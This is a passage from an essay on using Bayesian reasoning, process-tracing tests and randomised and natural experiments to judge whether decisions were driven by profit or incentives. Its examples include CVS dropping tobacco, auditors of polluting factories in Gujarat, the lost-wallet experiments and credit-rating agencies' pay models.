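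A more recent example is Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional committee on 21 February 1942, when he was attorney general of California and the government was preparing to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. There had been no sabotage, and Warren complained that many people took this to mean that the enemy had planned none. He called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him that saboteurs were waiting for a chosen date, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had. The chairman suggested that they would be fools to reveal their plans now, and Warren agreed. The psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed the testimony in *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, as did Yudkowsky later in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. Dawes wrote that Warren was governor and was answering a questioner, but the transcript, *Testimony of Hon.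 Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, shows that Warren raised the matter himself.

Yudkowsky objected that although a group of saboteurs might well wait, a winter without sabotage was still more likely if no such group existed. The lack of sabotage should therefore have made Warren less confident that there was one.

Some readers of the essay defended Warren by pointing out that he was comparing more than two possibilities. Suppose there was a 40% chance of no plot, a 30% chance of an impatient plot and a 30% chance of a patient one. Suppose also that a quiet winter was certain with no plot or a patient one, but only 20% likely with an impatient one. After the quiet winter, the probability of a patient plot rises from 30% to 39%, so Warren had a point, but the probability of any plot falls from 60% to 47%. Warren had ruled out this second conclusion by telling the committee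 that anyone who doubted the enemy's plans was living in "a fool's paradise". Once he was certain of a plot, he could use the quiet only to judge what kind it was. According to a history on the National Park Service website, the government conceded throughout that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast at the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a company whose files contain nothing about profit. The lack of any such record makes it less likely that the executives acted for money, though if they did, they are more likely to have been careful about what they wrote down.

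### CVS and cigarettes

In February 2014, CVS Caremark, the second-largest American drugstore chain, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores by October. The company expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue, while its largest competitor, Walgreen, still sold cigarettes (Felberbaum, 2014, *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*). CVS's leaders said that dropping tobacco would help them win more business from doctors and hospitals.

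Suppose that before the announcement we put the odds at 4 to 1 that the executives would decide based on profit. The rival explanation is that they would decide based on whether a health company ought to sell cigarettes, even if stopping lost money. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

A strict profit theory counts only the profit CVS could expect within a year or two. Cigarettes were selling and competitors were keeping them, so on this theory the probability that CVS would stop selling them was low, say 0.1. An elastic profit theory also allows explanations based on long-run profit, with no time limit. It fits either decision equally well, so the probability is 0.5. For the rival theory, we can use 0.6, because executives who disapproved of cigarettes might still have put off the decision.

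When CVS stops selling cigarettes, the likelihood ratio for the strict theory is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth. The odds fall from 4:1 to 4:6, a probability of 40%. For the elastic theory, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.6, and the odds fall only to 3.3:1, or 77%. If CVS had kept selling cigarettes, the ratios would have been 0.9 / 0.4 for the strict theory and 0.5 / 0.4 for the elastic one.

| Probability that profit decided it | Before the decision | If CVS withdraws | If CVS keeps selling |
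|---|---|---|---|
| Strict theory against the rival | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Elastic theory against the rival | 80% | 77% | 83% |

An elastic theory predicts little about what a company will do, so neither contrary nor favourable evidence changes its credibility much. CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco barely weakens the elastic theory, and continued sales would barely have strengthened it.

It breaks the rule to use the strict theory when a company behaves greedily and the elastic one when it doesn't. Someone who did this would go from 80% to 90% confidence if CVS kept selling, but only down to 77% if it withdrew. Those figures average 80% only if withdrawal was about 76% likely beforehand, and it was no more than 60% likely under any of the three explanations.

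### When a costly decision is evidence

The expense of a decision counts against the theory that a company acted for money only if it was greater than the gain the theory had allowed for in advance. If a theorist had said that a healthier image was worth at most $100 million a year to CVS, then giving up $200 million a year in profit would be strong evidence against the theory. If the theorist had allowed for $300 million, the theory would have predicted the same sacrifice. The same condition applies to an AI company that gives up revenue and cites safety.

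CVS sacrificed less than the full $2 billion, because that figure was revenue and much of it would have gone to paying for the cigarettes. PBS put it at 1.6% of the company's total revenue. CVS estimated that the decision would reduce annual earnings by 17 cents a share, and said it expected other opportunities it had found to make up for the lost profit. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, thought dropping tobacco would give it an advantage in making deals with physicians. Drug Store News reported that the company also kept the five-year projections it had given analysts seven weeks earlier.

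If the executives believed all this, they expected to lose little or nothing over five years, and withdrawal was fairly likely under a profit theory with a five-year horizon. The probability of 0.1 suits only a theory with a shorter horizon. But CVS's executives, like Merck's, had shareholders to reassure, so these statements are weaker evidence than a forecast written for the executives before they decided.

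The company's later results are even weaker evidence. Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco* reports that CVS's revenue rose 9.9% in 2014 to $139.4 billion. The executives could not have known this in February, and the stores sold cigarettes until September. Much of the growth came from the pharmacy services division, which might have grown just as fast if the stores had kept selling tobacco.

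Executives who overestimate what a better reputation will earn may lose a great deal of money while trying to make a profit. The loss is therefore evidence of conscience only if we have some reason to think they expected it. A chief executive who gives up the shareholders' profit but keeps his own bonus has sacrificed only other people's money, so the decision is weak evidence about his own motives.

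### Van Evera's four tests

Researchers who study a single decision usually have a handful of clues, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts such clues into four tests, based on whether the theory requires the clue and whether a rival explanation could easily produce it too.

A **hoop test** is one that a theory must pass to stay in contention, though passing does little to confirm it. For example, if branch managers closed accounts to earn a bonus, they must have been eligible for one. Pay records showing that they weren't would count strongly against the theory. Showing that they were eligible would add little support, because most managers who are eligible for bonuses also do many things for other reasons.

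A **smoking-gun test** strongly confirms a theory that passes it, but failing it weakens the theory only a little. For example, an email from a finance director ordering staff to postpone a recall until after the company calculates bonuses would be hard to explain without a financial motive. But most people who delay a recall for money don't write that down, so the lack of such an email proves little.

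**A doubly decisive test** confirms one explanation and eliminates the other. Suppose three directors decided to close a factory at a single meeting, which was recorded in full without their knowledge. If they talked only about the savings and agreed that they would otherwise keep the factory open, the recording is nearly conclusive evidence that they acted for money. It would be nearly conclusive evidence against that motive if they talked only about a dangerous boiler.

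**A straw-in-the-wind test** makes a claim about motive only slightly more or less likely. A chief executive who often talks about shareholder value is perhaps a little more likely to have made a particular decision for profit, but chief executives with all kinds of motives talk that way.

Each of the four tests corresponds to a different pair of probabilities. The figures below are again illustrative. The last two columns start from a 50% chance that the company acted for money.

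| Test | Chance of the clue if it was for money | Chance of the clue under the rival | Money theory if we find the clue | Money theory if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

Fairfield and Charman think the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence varies by degree and a name can make a clue sound stronger than it is. They cite an illustration by the political scientist Andrew Bennett in which a smoking gun has a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise someone's confidence in the theory from 50% to 80%, which is less than most people would require before calling evidence a smoking gun.

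### Weighing clues in decibels

Fairfield and Charman prefer to estimate the likelihood ratio of each clue directly and express it in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound. The weight of a clue is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, the level they suggest for decisive evidence. The scale lets us add the weights of clues instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. The smallest change in loudness that people notice is about 3 decibels, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. The statistician I. J. Good thought that nobody could judge their own confidence more finely than 1 decibel.

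On this scale, CVS's withdrawal counts against the strict profit theory by almost 8 decibels and against the elastic theory by 0.8, which is less than Good thought a person could detect.

Fairfield and Charman tried the method on a 2005 Chilean tax reform, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax break that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the opposition feared losing votes after the president publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encouraged compromise. Another, an incentive theory, was that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose because they now held fewer of the assets that qualified for the tax break.

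The governing coalition had considered ending the tax break several times before but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged that this history favoured Fairfield's explanation over the party-system theory by 30 decibels, since the party system had stayed the same and could hardly explain why the right changed its mind. They judged that it favoured her explanation over the incentive theory by only 3 decibels, because the supporters' assets had changed.

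Fairfield and Charman also had interviews in which the former president and a finance ministry official credited the president's challenge. The story made both men's government look good, so they might have told it even if it was false. Fairfield and Charman therefore asked how likely the men were to tell it under each explanation, rather than deciding whether it was true and then treating it as a fact. They settled on 10 decibels in favour of Fairfield's account. The same question applies to a company's press release, or to the Wells Fargo directors' finding that managers had withheld information from them.

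Together, these two clues favour Fairfield's explanation over the incentive theory by 13 decibels, or about 20 to 1. Their weights can be added only if the weight of the second clue takes the first into account. If ten newspapers report the same leaked memo, the tenth report adds almost nothing, because it was nearly certain once the other nine had appeared. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one clue because a president and his officials would have discussed the reform with each other.

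### Invented numbers and mixed motives

Fairfield and Charman largely agree with the objection that the probabilities are made up. A physicist can often calculate how likely a measurement is under a theory, but there is no clear procedure for turning an interview into a number, and they warn that numbers may make vague judgments look precise. If a range is given instead of a single figure, its endpoints are arbitrary instead. The method is also laborious. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

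The result in the CVS example depends heavily on an invented number, the probability of withdrawal under the strict theory. With a probability of 0.1, the strict theory ended at 40%. With 0.15 it would have ended at 50%, and with 0.2 at 57%. Nobody can tell by reflection whether 0.1 or 0.2 is more accurate, so we can't say from this example whether profit was more likely than not to have decided the matter. Two other conclusions depend less on the exact number. Withdrawal counts against the strict theory for any probability below 0.6, and it counts against the strict theory more than against the elastic one for any probability below 0.5.

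Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting odds. A reader who began at 20 to 1 for the strict theory would still think it 77% likely after the withdrawal, while a reader who began at even odds would think it 14% likely. The two readers disagree about CVS's motives but agree on how strongly the announcement counts against the theory. The numbers are most useful for telling whether people disagree about the evidence or started from different beliefs.

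Mixed motives are harder to handle than the calculation for CVS suggests, because it treated profit and principle as exclusive alternatives and the executives may have cared about both. Fairfield and Charman recommend dividing a mixture into separate hypotheses. For presidents who broke their promises to protect domestic industry, for example, they list five, ranging from a predominant wish to serve the voters, through an even balance, to a predominant wish for corrupt gains. They admit it is hard to say where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins.

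Under the but-for test, a motive was a primary driver if the company would have decided differently without it. For two motives, this gives a cleaner division into four cases, exactly one of which must be true: the decision depended on money but not principle, on principle but not money, on both, or on neither. Money was a primary driver in the first and third cases, but it is hard to find evidence that distinguishes the four. A memo full of profit forecasts is likely whenever executives cared about money at all, so it doesn't show whether they would have acted without the money.

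Bayes' rule doesn't require explanations to be mutually exclusive. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) point out in *Understanding Bayesianism* that it only rearranges the rule for the probability that two things are both true, so it holds for any claims. But if two motives can both be real, evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. For example, proof that CVS's executives hated cigarettes would not show that they were indifferent to profit.

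### Proving that an industry captured its regulator

Scholars have faced these problems for decades in arguments about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the agency that regulates it to serve the industry's interests. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous, wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, a rule that benefits large firms was probably meant to. The economist Roger Noll saw that this was close to a tautology, because any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Since a winner is almost certain to exist whether or not there was capture, the likelihood ratio of finding one is close to 1.

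Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. Someone who claims that an industry captured its regulator should:

- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the interest of the industry;
- show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

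Motive alone does not meet the last requirement. Carpenter and Moss quote a character in a P. D. James novel who says that every death would be suspicious "if one looked only at motive".

Even written evidence of intent may not be enough to prove an incentive theory. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" and would shield the railroads from harsher laws. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. It is good evidence of what one industry adviser hoped for, but it doesn't show that the commission did what he predicted or that the railroads made it do so.

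Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but think that false accusations of capture are currently much more common. Others doubt that anyone can apply the standard objectively. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars usually define capture by reference to the public interest, which is a matter of values, and that they have not found an objective way to identify it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking the public interest from the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives researchers something definite to compare an agency's decisions with, but it can't detect capture in the legislature. Stigler's main examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, came mostly from state legislatures.

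Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting the standard. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate, and that the board was no exception. Many people also argued that its rules harmed the public. But Carpenter and Moss still find the last requirement hard to prove, that the airlines' own efforts caused the board to favour them.

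## Randomised experiments that change what people stand to gain

Researchers can more easily prove that an incentive caused something when they can change the incentive themselves. If they choose at random whose incentive changes, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including honesty, habit and knowledge. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would produce, the change in incentive caused the difference. This is close to running the but-for test on real people, except that the result applies to groups rather than individuals.

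### When factories choose their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. An incentive theory predicts that auditors will understate the pollution, because a factory can replace an auditor who reports a violation.

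Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this prediction on 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

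Late in the second year, the engineers also checked factories under the old system without telling the auditors. For airborne dust, the auditors had reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range. The engineers found 59% of readings over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

The engineers did not find the bunching below the limit that appeared in the auditors' figures, which is evidence against two innocent explanations. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most of them could meet, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too.

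Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' to show compliance, and Duflo and colleagues took this gap as the rate of false reports. Under the new system the gap was 23 points smaller, a fall of about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

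This fall could have occurred without any auditor changing his behaviour if the new system had attracted more honest firms, which would be selection of the kind Alchian described. But some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Neither a firm's character nor its wealth can explain a difference between two sets of its own reports. A firm might have sent its more careful staff to the factories where engineers were likely to check, but that would itself be a response to the incentive.

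The comparison within firms gives weaker evidence when it also accounts for how much the factories really polluted, which the engineers measured for a smaller sample. In that sample, the same firms still understated pollution less under the new system, by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). If the system made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

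The factories also responded. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. That is what one would expect of factories trying to avoid penalties, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

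More scrutiny seems to have achieved less when firms were not close to a penalty. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel experiment in which extra visits by government inspectors doubled inspections from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly.

The audit experiment introduced its changes as a package, so it can't show which of them worked. It also doesn't establish which payoff the auditors had been pursuing. They may have wanted to keep clients who expected a favourable report, or to save the cost of taking measurements. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings. Both motives are financial, but a higher fee would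 address only the second.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But no randomly chosen group had the rest of the package without the bonus, so this inference assumes that nothing else changed for those factories at the same time. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone, since an auditor who earned more but faced no checks could simply keep the extra money.

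### Wallets with money in them

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people become more dishonest as dishonesty pays better, using 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. At the reception desk of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, a research assistant told an employee he had found a wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some, chosen at random, also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local money.

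Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees there emailed the owners of 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

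The researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results and offered a cash bonus for the most accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that employees would report 73% of the empty wallets, 65% of those with the smaller sum and 55% of those with the larger one. A group of 279 academic economists did somewhat better, predicting 69%, 69% and 66% on average, but only 29% of them correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount. Most of these forecasters overestimated other people's self-interest, as did the students who underestimated how many of their peers would give blood for free.

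Cohn and colleagues tested whether self-interest could still explain the results because employees feared punishment, hoped for a reward, or kept the cash and returned the rest. Security cameras, the presence of other people and the strictness of American states' lost-property laws did not explain the difference. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money.

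The researchers' explanation is that people dislike thinking of themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it has more money in it. They tested for this feeling separately, using surveys. People said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money, while the key, which was of no use to the finder, made no reliable difference. The key did raise the reporting rate by 9 percentage points, which suggests that employees also cared about the owner. The survey evidence is weaker than the evidence from the wallets because it depends on what people say about an imagined situation.

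The study also ranked countries by how often employees emailed the owner, and China came last. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that an employee who keeps a wallet safe until the owner comes back for it is honest too. They repeated the experiment in China and went back to ask for the wallets. Employees had emailed about only 27.4% of them, but the team recovered 77.8%, according to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Email is also an unusual way for ordinary people in China to contact someone. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), finders could contact the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and they reported 59.3% of the wallets, though other differences between the experiments rule out a direct comparison.

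These results are a good reason to distrust the ranking of countries, but they weaken the finding about money less. An employee who never uses email is equally likely to receive a wallet with or without cash, so not using email lowers the response rate for both kinds of wallet. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn point out in *A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures* that the Chinese team also found that employees emailed more often when a wallet contained money.

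However, in the Chinese experiment, wallets with money came back complete less often than those without. Tannenbaum and colleagues replied that this comparison is unfair, because nobody can steal money from a wallet that has none. When they simulated the experiment assuming that the contents did not affect honesty, the comparison still produced a statistically significant difference 41% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Still, money was missing from about 10% of the recovered wallets that had contained it. Money had no clear effect on whether the experimenters could recover a wallet at all. The Chinese data therefore give more support to the claim that money makes people more likely to contact the owner than to the claim that it makes them more honest.

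(The two teams also disagreed about whether people in more collectivist parts of China were more likely to keep wallets safe. Tannenbaum and colleagues traced that result to a mistake in the regression, and the statistician who wrote *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) agreed with them about the mistake.)

Hung and colleagues' online experiments suggest another possible explanation for the effect of money. Their Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet was empty than when it held a large sum. If employees elsewhere had the same suspicion, some may have ignored the empty wallets out of caution.

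### Giving people an easy way out

Psychological egoism, which Feinberg criticised for counting any satisfaction as a selfish gain, is harder to test because the supposed gain is a feeling. The psychologist Daniel Batson made progress by testing one feeling at a time. He began with the idea that we help people who are suffering because watching them is unpleasant and we want that feeling to stop. Walking away would also stop it, so, as In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, people who only want to end their own discomfort should help less when it is easy to leave. An easy exit should not reduce helping among people who want the other person's suffering to end, because leaving does not end it.

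In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks. The students could then offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The researchers varied how much empathy the students felt for Elaine and whether those who refused would have to go on watching. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives the share of each group who offered to take her place:

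| | Could stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

(The page gives 62% for the low-empathy students who had to keep watching, but the other percentages imply groups of 11, and 7 out of 11 is 64%.)

The students with little empathy behaved as the egoist predicted, and most did not help Elaine when they could stop watching her receive shocks. Nearly all of those with more empathy helped, even when they had an easy way out. The groups were tiny, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one student, but the difference between 18% and 91% is eight students out of eleven. In more than half a dozen later experiments with this design, low-empathy participants consistently helped less when escape was easy.

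In later experiments, people who felt empathy still helped more, even when they could easily put the victim out of their minds. This is evidence against the egoist's reply that people help because leaving the room wouldn't stop them from thinking about what they saw, which was how Lincoln explained rescuing the piglets.

Another reply is that empathic people look forward to the pleasure of seeing the victim recover. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson's group told participants that a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, then offered them news of that person. If empathic people wanted that pleasure, they should have been keener to hear the news when it was likely to be good. The results did not fit that pattern. The egoists' replies could be tested because each one named a particular feeling, and the predictions tested here failed.

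The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues made a different objection in 1997. They argued that the conditions that produce empathy also make people feel that the other person is partly themselves, so helping is not entirely selfless. In three studies, empathy no longer predicted people's stated willingness to help once the researchers accounted for this feeling of "oneness". If they were right, it is unclear whether a mother who helps her son because she feels he is part of her is being selfish, and another experiment may not settle it.

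Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, considered the experimental support for altruism impressive, but the dispute continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, revised 2025) attributes part of the disagreement to the many meanings that philosophers and scientists give the word "altruism". The experiments count most strongly against the version of egoism that Batson tested first.

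His method is also useful for studying companies, because it separates motives that usually lead to the same act. For the food company that finds glass in its jars, the easy way out would be a law protecting it from lawsuits. If companies with that protection recalled dangerous products as often as before, fear of lawsuits would be a poor explanation of their recalls.

### From an average to a single decision

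All of these experiments measure average effects, and an average can hide people who responded in opposite ways. Adding money to the wallets raised the reporting rate from 40% to 51%. This could have happened because the money led 11% of employees to report a wallet they would otherwise have ignored and affected nobody else, or because it led 31% to report the wallet and another 20% to keep one they would otherwise have reported. No employee received the same wallet both with and without money, so researchers can't tell from the data which happened. The experiment refutes the claim that more money makes people in general less likely to report a wallet, but a particular employee may still have kept one for the cash.

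The Gujarat experiment comes closer to explaining individual decisions because its effect was large. If we take the estimated rates at face value, about 29 in every 100 readings were false under the old system and about 5 under the new one. The new system must then have prevented at least 24 of those 29, and more if it caused any false readings of its own. So at least four in five of the old system's false readings pass the but-for test, with the whole package of incentives as the cause.

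The 80% figure doesn't identify which false readings would have been honest under different incentives. For any one false reading from a Surat dye works in 2010, it is a reasonable starting probability, which evidence about that auditor could then raise or lower. It would be a poor starting point for an accountant in London, who works under different rules and may have more to lose from a scandal, and a worse one for a board deciding whether to close a factory, which has little in common with recording a pollution reading.

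Decisions that a company makes thousands of times are easier to study than a board's past decision, which nobody can repeat with the money removed. Wells Fargo, for example, slowed the growth of its sales goals and tightened supervision at about the same time. If the bank had instead eased the targets at half of its branches, chosen at random, and supervised all of them equally, it could have measured how much the targets contributed to the fake accounts. It would still have needed other evidence to explain why its executives had set those targets.

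## Natural experiments in which the paymaster or the owner changes

Companies rarely let researchers decide at random who pays them, but they sometimes change their own arrangements. When this changes their incentives, it creates a natural experiment, which researchers can use almost as if they had arranged it themselves. They still need a comparison group to show what would have happened without the change. Bond-rating agencies have a good one, because two large agencies usually rate the same bond.

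### Standard & Poor's starts charging the companies it rates

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest. Companies with higher grades can usually borrow more cheaply. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold its ratings to investors, who wanted to know which bonds were safe. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its main rival, Moody's, had made the same switch four years earlier.

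An agency that depends on issuers for its fees has a reason to please them, so an incentive theory predicts that S&P's ratings rose when it began charging issuers in July 1974. The economy and the mix of companies issuing bonds were also changing, so comparing S&P's ratings before and after that date would be a poor test. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, therefore used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. A recession or a weak balance sheet should affect both agencies' ratings and leave the gap between them about the same. Moody's charged issuers throughout the years studied, 1971 to 1978, so only S&P's paymaster changed.

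Before the switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category and leaving the rest unchanged. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year.

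The benchmark can't rule out another cause of the average rise, such as S&P getting a more lenient head of ratings in 1974. But such a person would presumably have been lenient with everyone. Instead, as an incentive theory predicts, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

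### Flattery or better information

A more serious rival explanation is that an agency may learn more about a company that hires it, because the company may share internal forecasts and plans that outsiders never see. If the agency had been giving companies lower ratings because it knew too little about them, the extra information would make its ratings both higher and more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that this explained the rise found by Jiang and colleagues.

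Both explanations predict the average rise, so it can't separate them (a case of observational equivalence). They differ on how the companies should have done afterwards. If S&P was only flattering its clients, the companies it favoured should have done no better than their old ratings implied. Bonsall found that when agencies paid by issuers gave more optimistic ratings, higher profits tended to follow. Cheaper borrowing would itself raise profits, but a saving of $51,000 a year, on what must have been a bond of about $51 million, is too small to explain much.

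He also found that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. When the two kinds of agency disagreed about a bond, dealers tended to quote a narrower gap between their buying and selling prices. Dealers widen that gap when they fear that the person they are trading with knows something they don't, so a narrower gap suggests that the ratings gave the market useful information.

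This is good evidence against the claim that the fees bought only inflated ratings, but weaker evidence against the claim that they bought some. Suppose an agency learns enough from issuers to correct 15 ratings in every 100, and inflates 5 others to please its largest clients. Its ratings are more accurate overall, but those five still pass the but-for test, because the agency would not have inflated them without the fees. Bonsall's findings describe ratings on average, while the suspicion is mainly about the bonds that brought in the highest fees.

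The rise was concentrated where credit quality was low and where fees were high. Low credit quality fits both explanations, because private information probably matters most for companies that might fail. High fees fit flattery better, because they tend to come from large borrowers. Investors already know a good deal about these companies, so an agency should have had less to learn from them. The most informative test would compare bonds with the same new rating. If those with high fees defaulted more often than those with low fees, S&P had inflated their ratings. But few companies defaulted in the later 1970s, so even this test might not have given a clear answer.

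The 1974 switch therefore shows fairly convincingly that who paid S&P affected its ratings. It doesn't settle how much of the effect was favouritism, and a mixture of the two explanations fits the evidence better than either alone.

Ratings paid for by investors were not necessarily neutral either. An investor who owns a bond wants it to have a high rating, and one who is betting against the company wants a low one. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. The firm had said it did not know whether its clients held such positions, but in some cases its staff did know. Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li later ran an experiment, described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, in which business students played rating analysts. The students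 gave higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from the company's success, and lower ones when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and might notice it.

Students with no career at stake are an imperfect substitute for analysts, but the experiment raises a problem for the usual reading of 1974, which treats the later rise in S&P's ratings as the start of a bias. If S&P's subscribers had wanted harsh ratings, some of that rise would have corrected an earlier bias. The gap between the agencies' ratings doesn't show which agency was more accurate.

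### Moody's gets new shareholders

Moody's provides a second test because its owner changed while its paymaster stayed the same. In October 2000, Dun & Bradstreet spun it off as a company with its own shares. Former employees later told the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that the culture had changed from one like a university department's to one that put revenue first.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2012), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, an early draft, reversed the earlier method by using S&P as the benchmark for Moody's. Moody's was on average 0.30 notches (the smallest steps on the rating scale) tougher than S&P on bonds issued from 1995 to 1999, and 0.29 notches more generous on bonds issued from 2001 to 2005. S&P's ratings showed no change, and Moody's became more generous mainly to large issuers and to companies close to earning a better grade.

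Better information is a much less plausible explanation here, because a change of shareholders doesn't give analysts new access to the companies they rate. But "going public" is slightly misleading, since Dun & Bradstreet was already listed and Moody's had therefore belonged to outside shareholders all along. One change was that Moody's senior managers began to receive shares and options in the company itself. The result therefore supports a theory about managers' pay at least as well as a theory about shareholders' greed.

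It also shows that the paymaster alone does not determine how strict an agency is. Both agencies charged issuers in the late 1990s, yet Moody's was stricter. Similarly, Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, was more lenient and no more accurate. These comparisons are weaker evidence about incentives than a change within one company, because whole companies differ in many other ways. But they refute the claim that an agency paid by issuers is always more lenient than one paid by investors.

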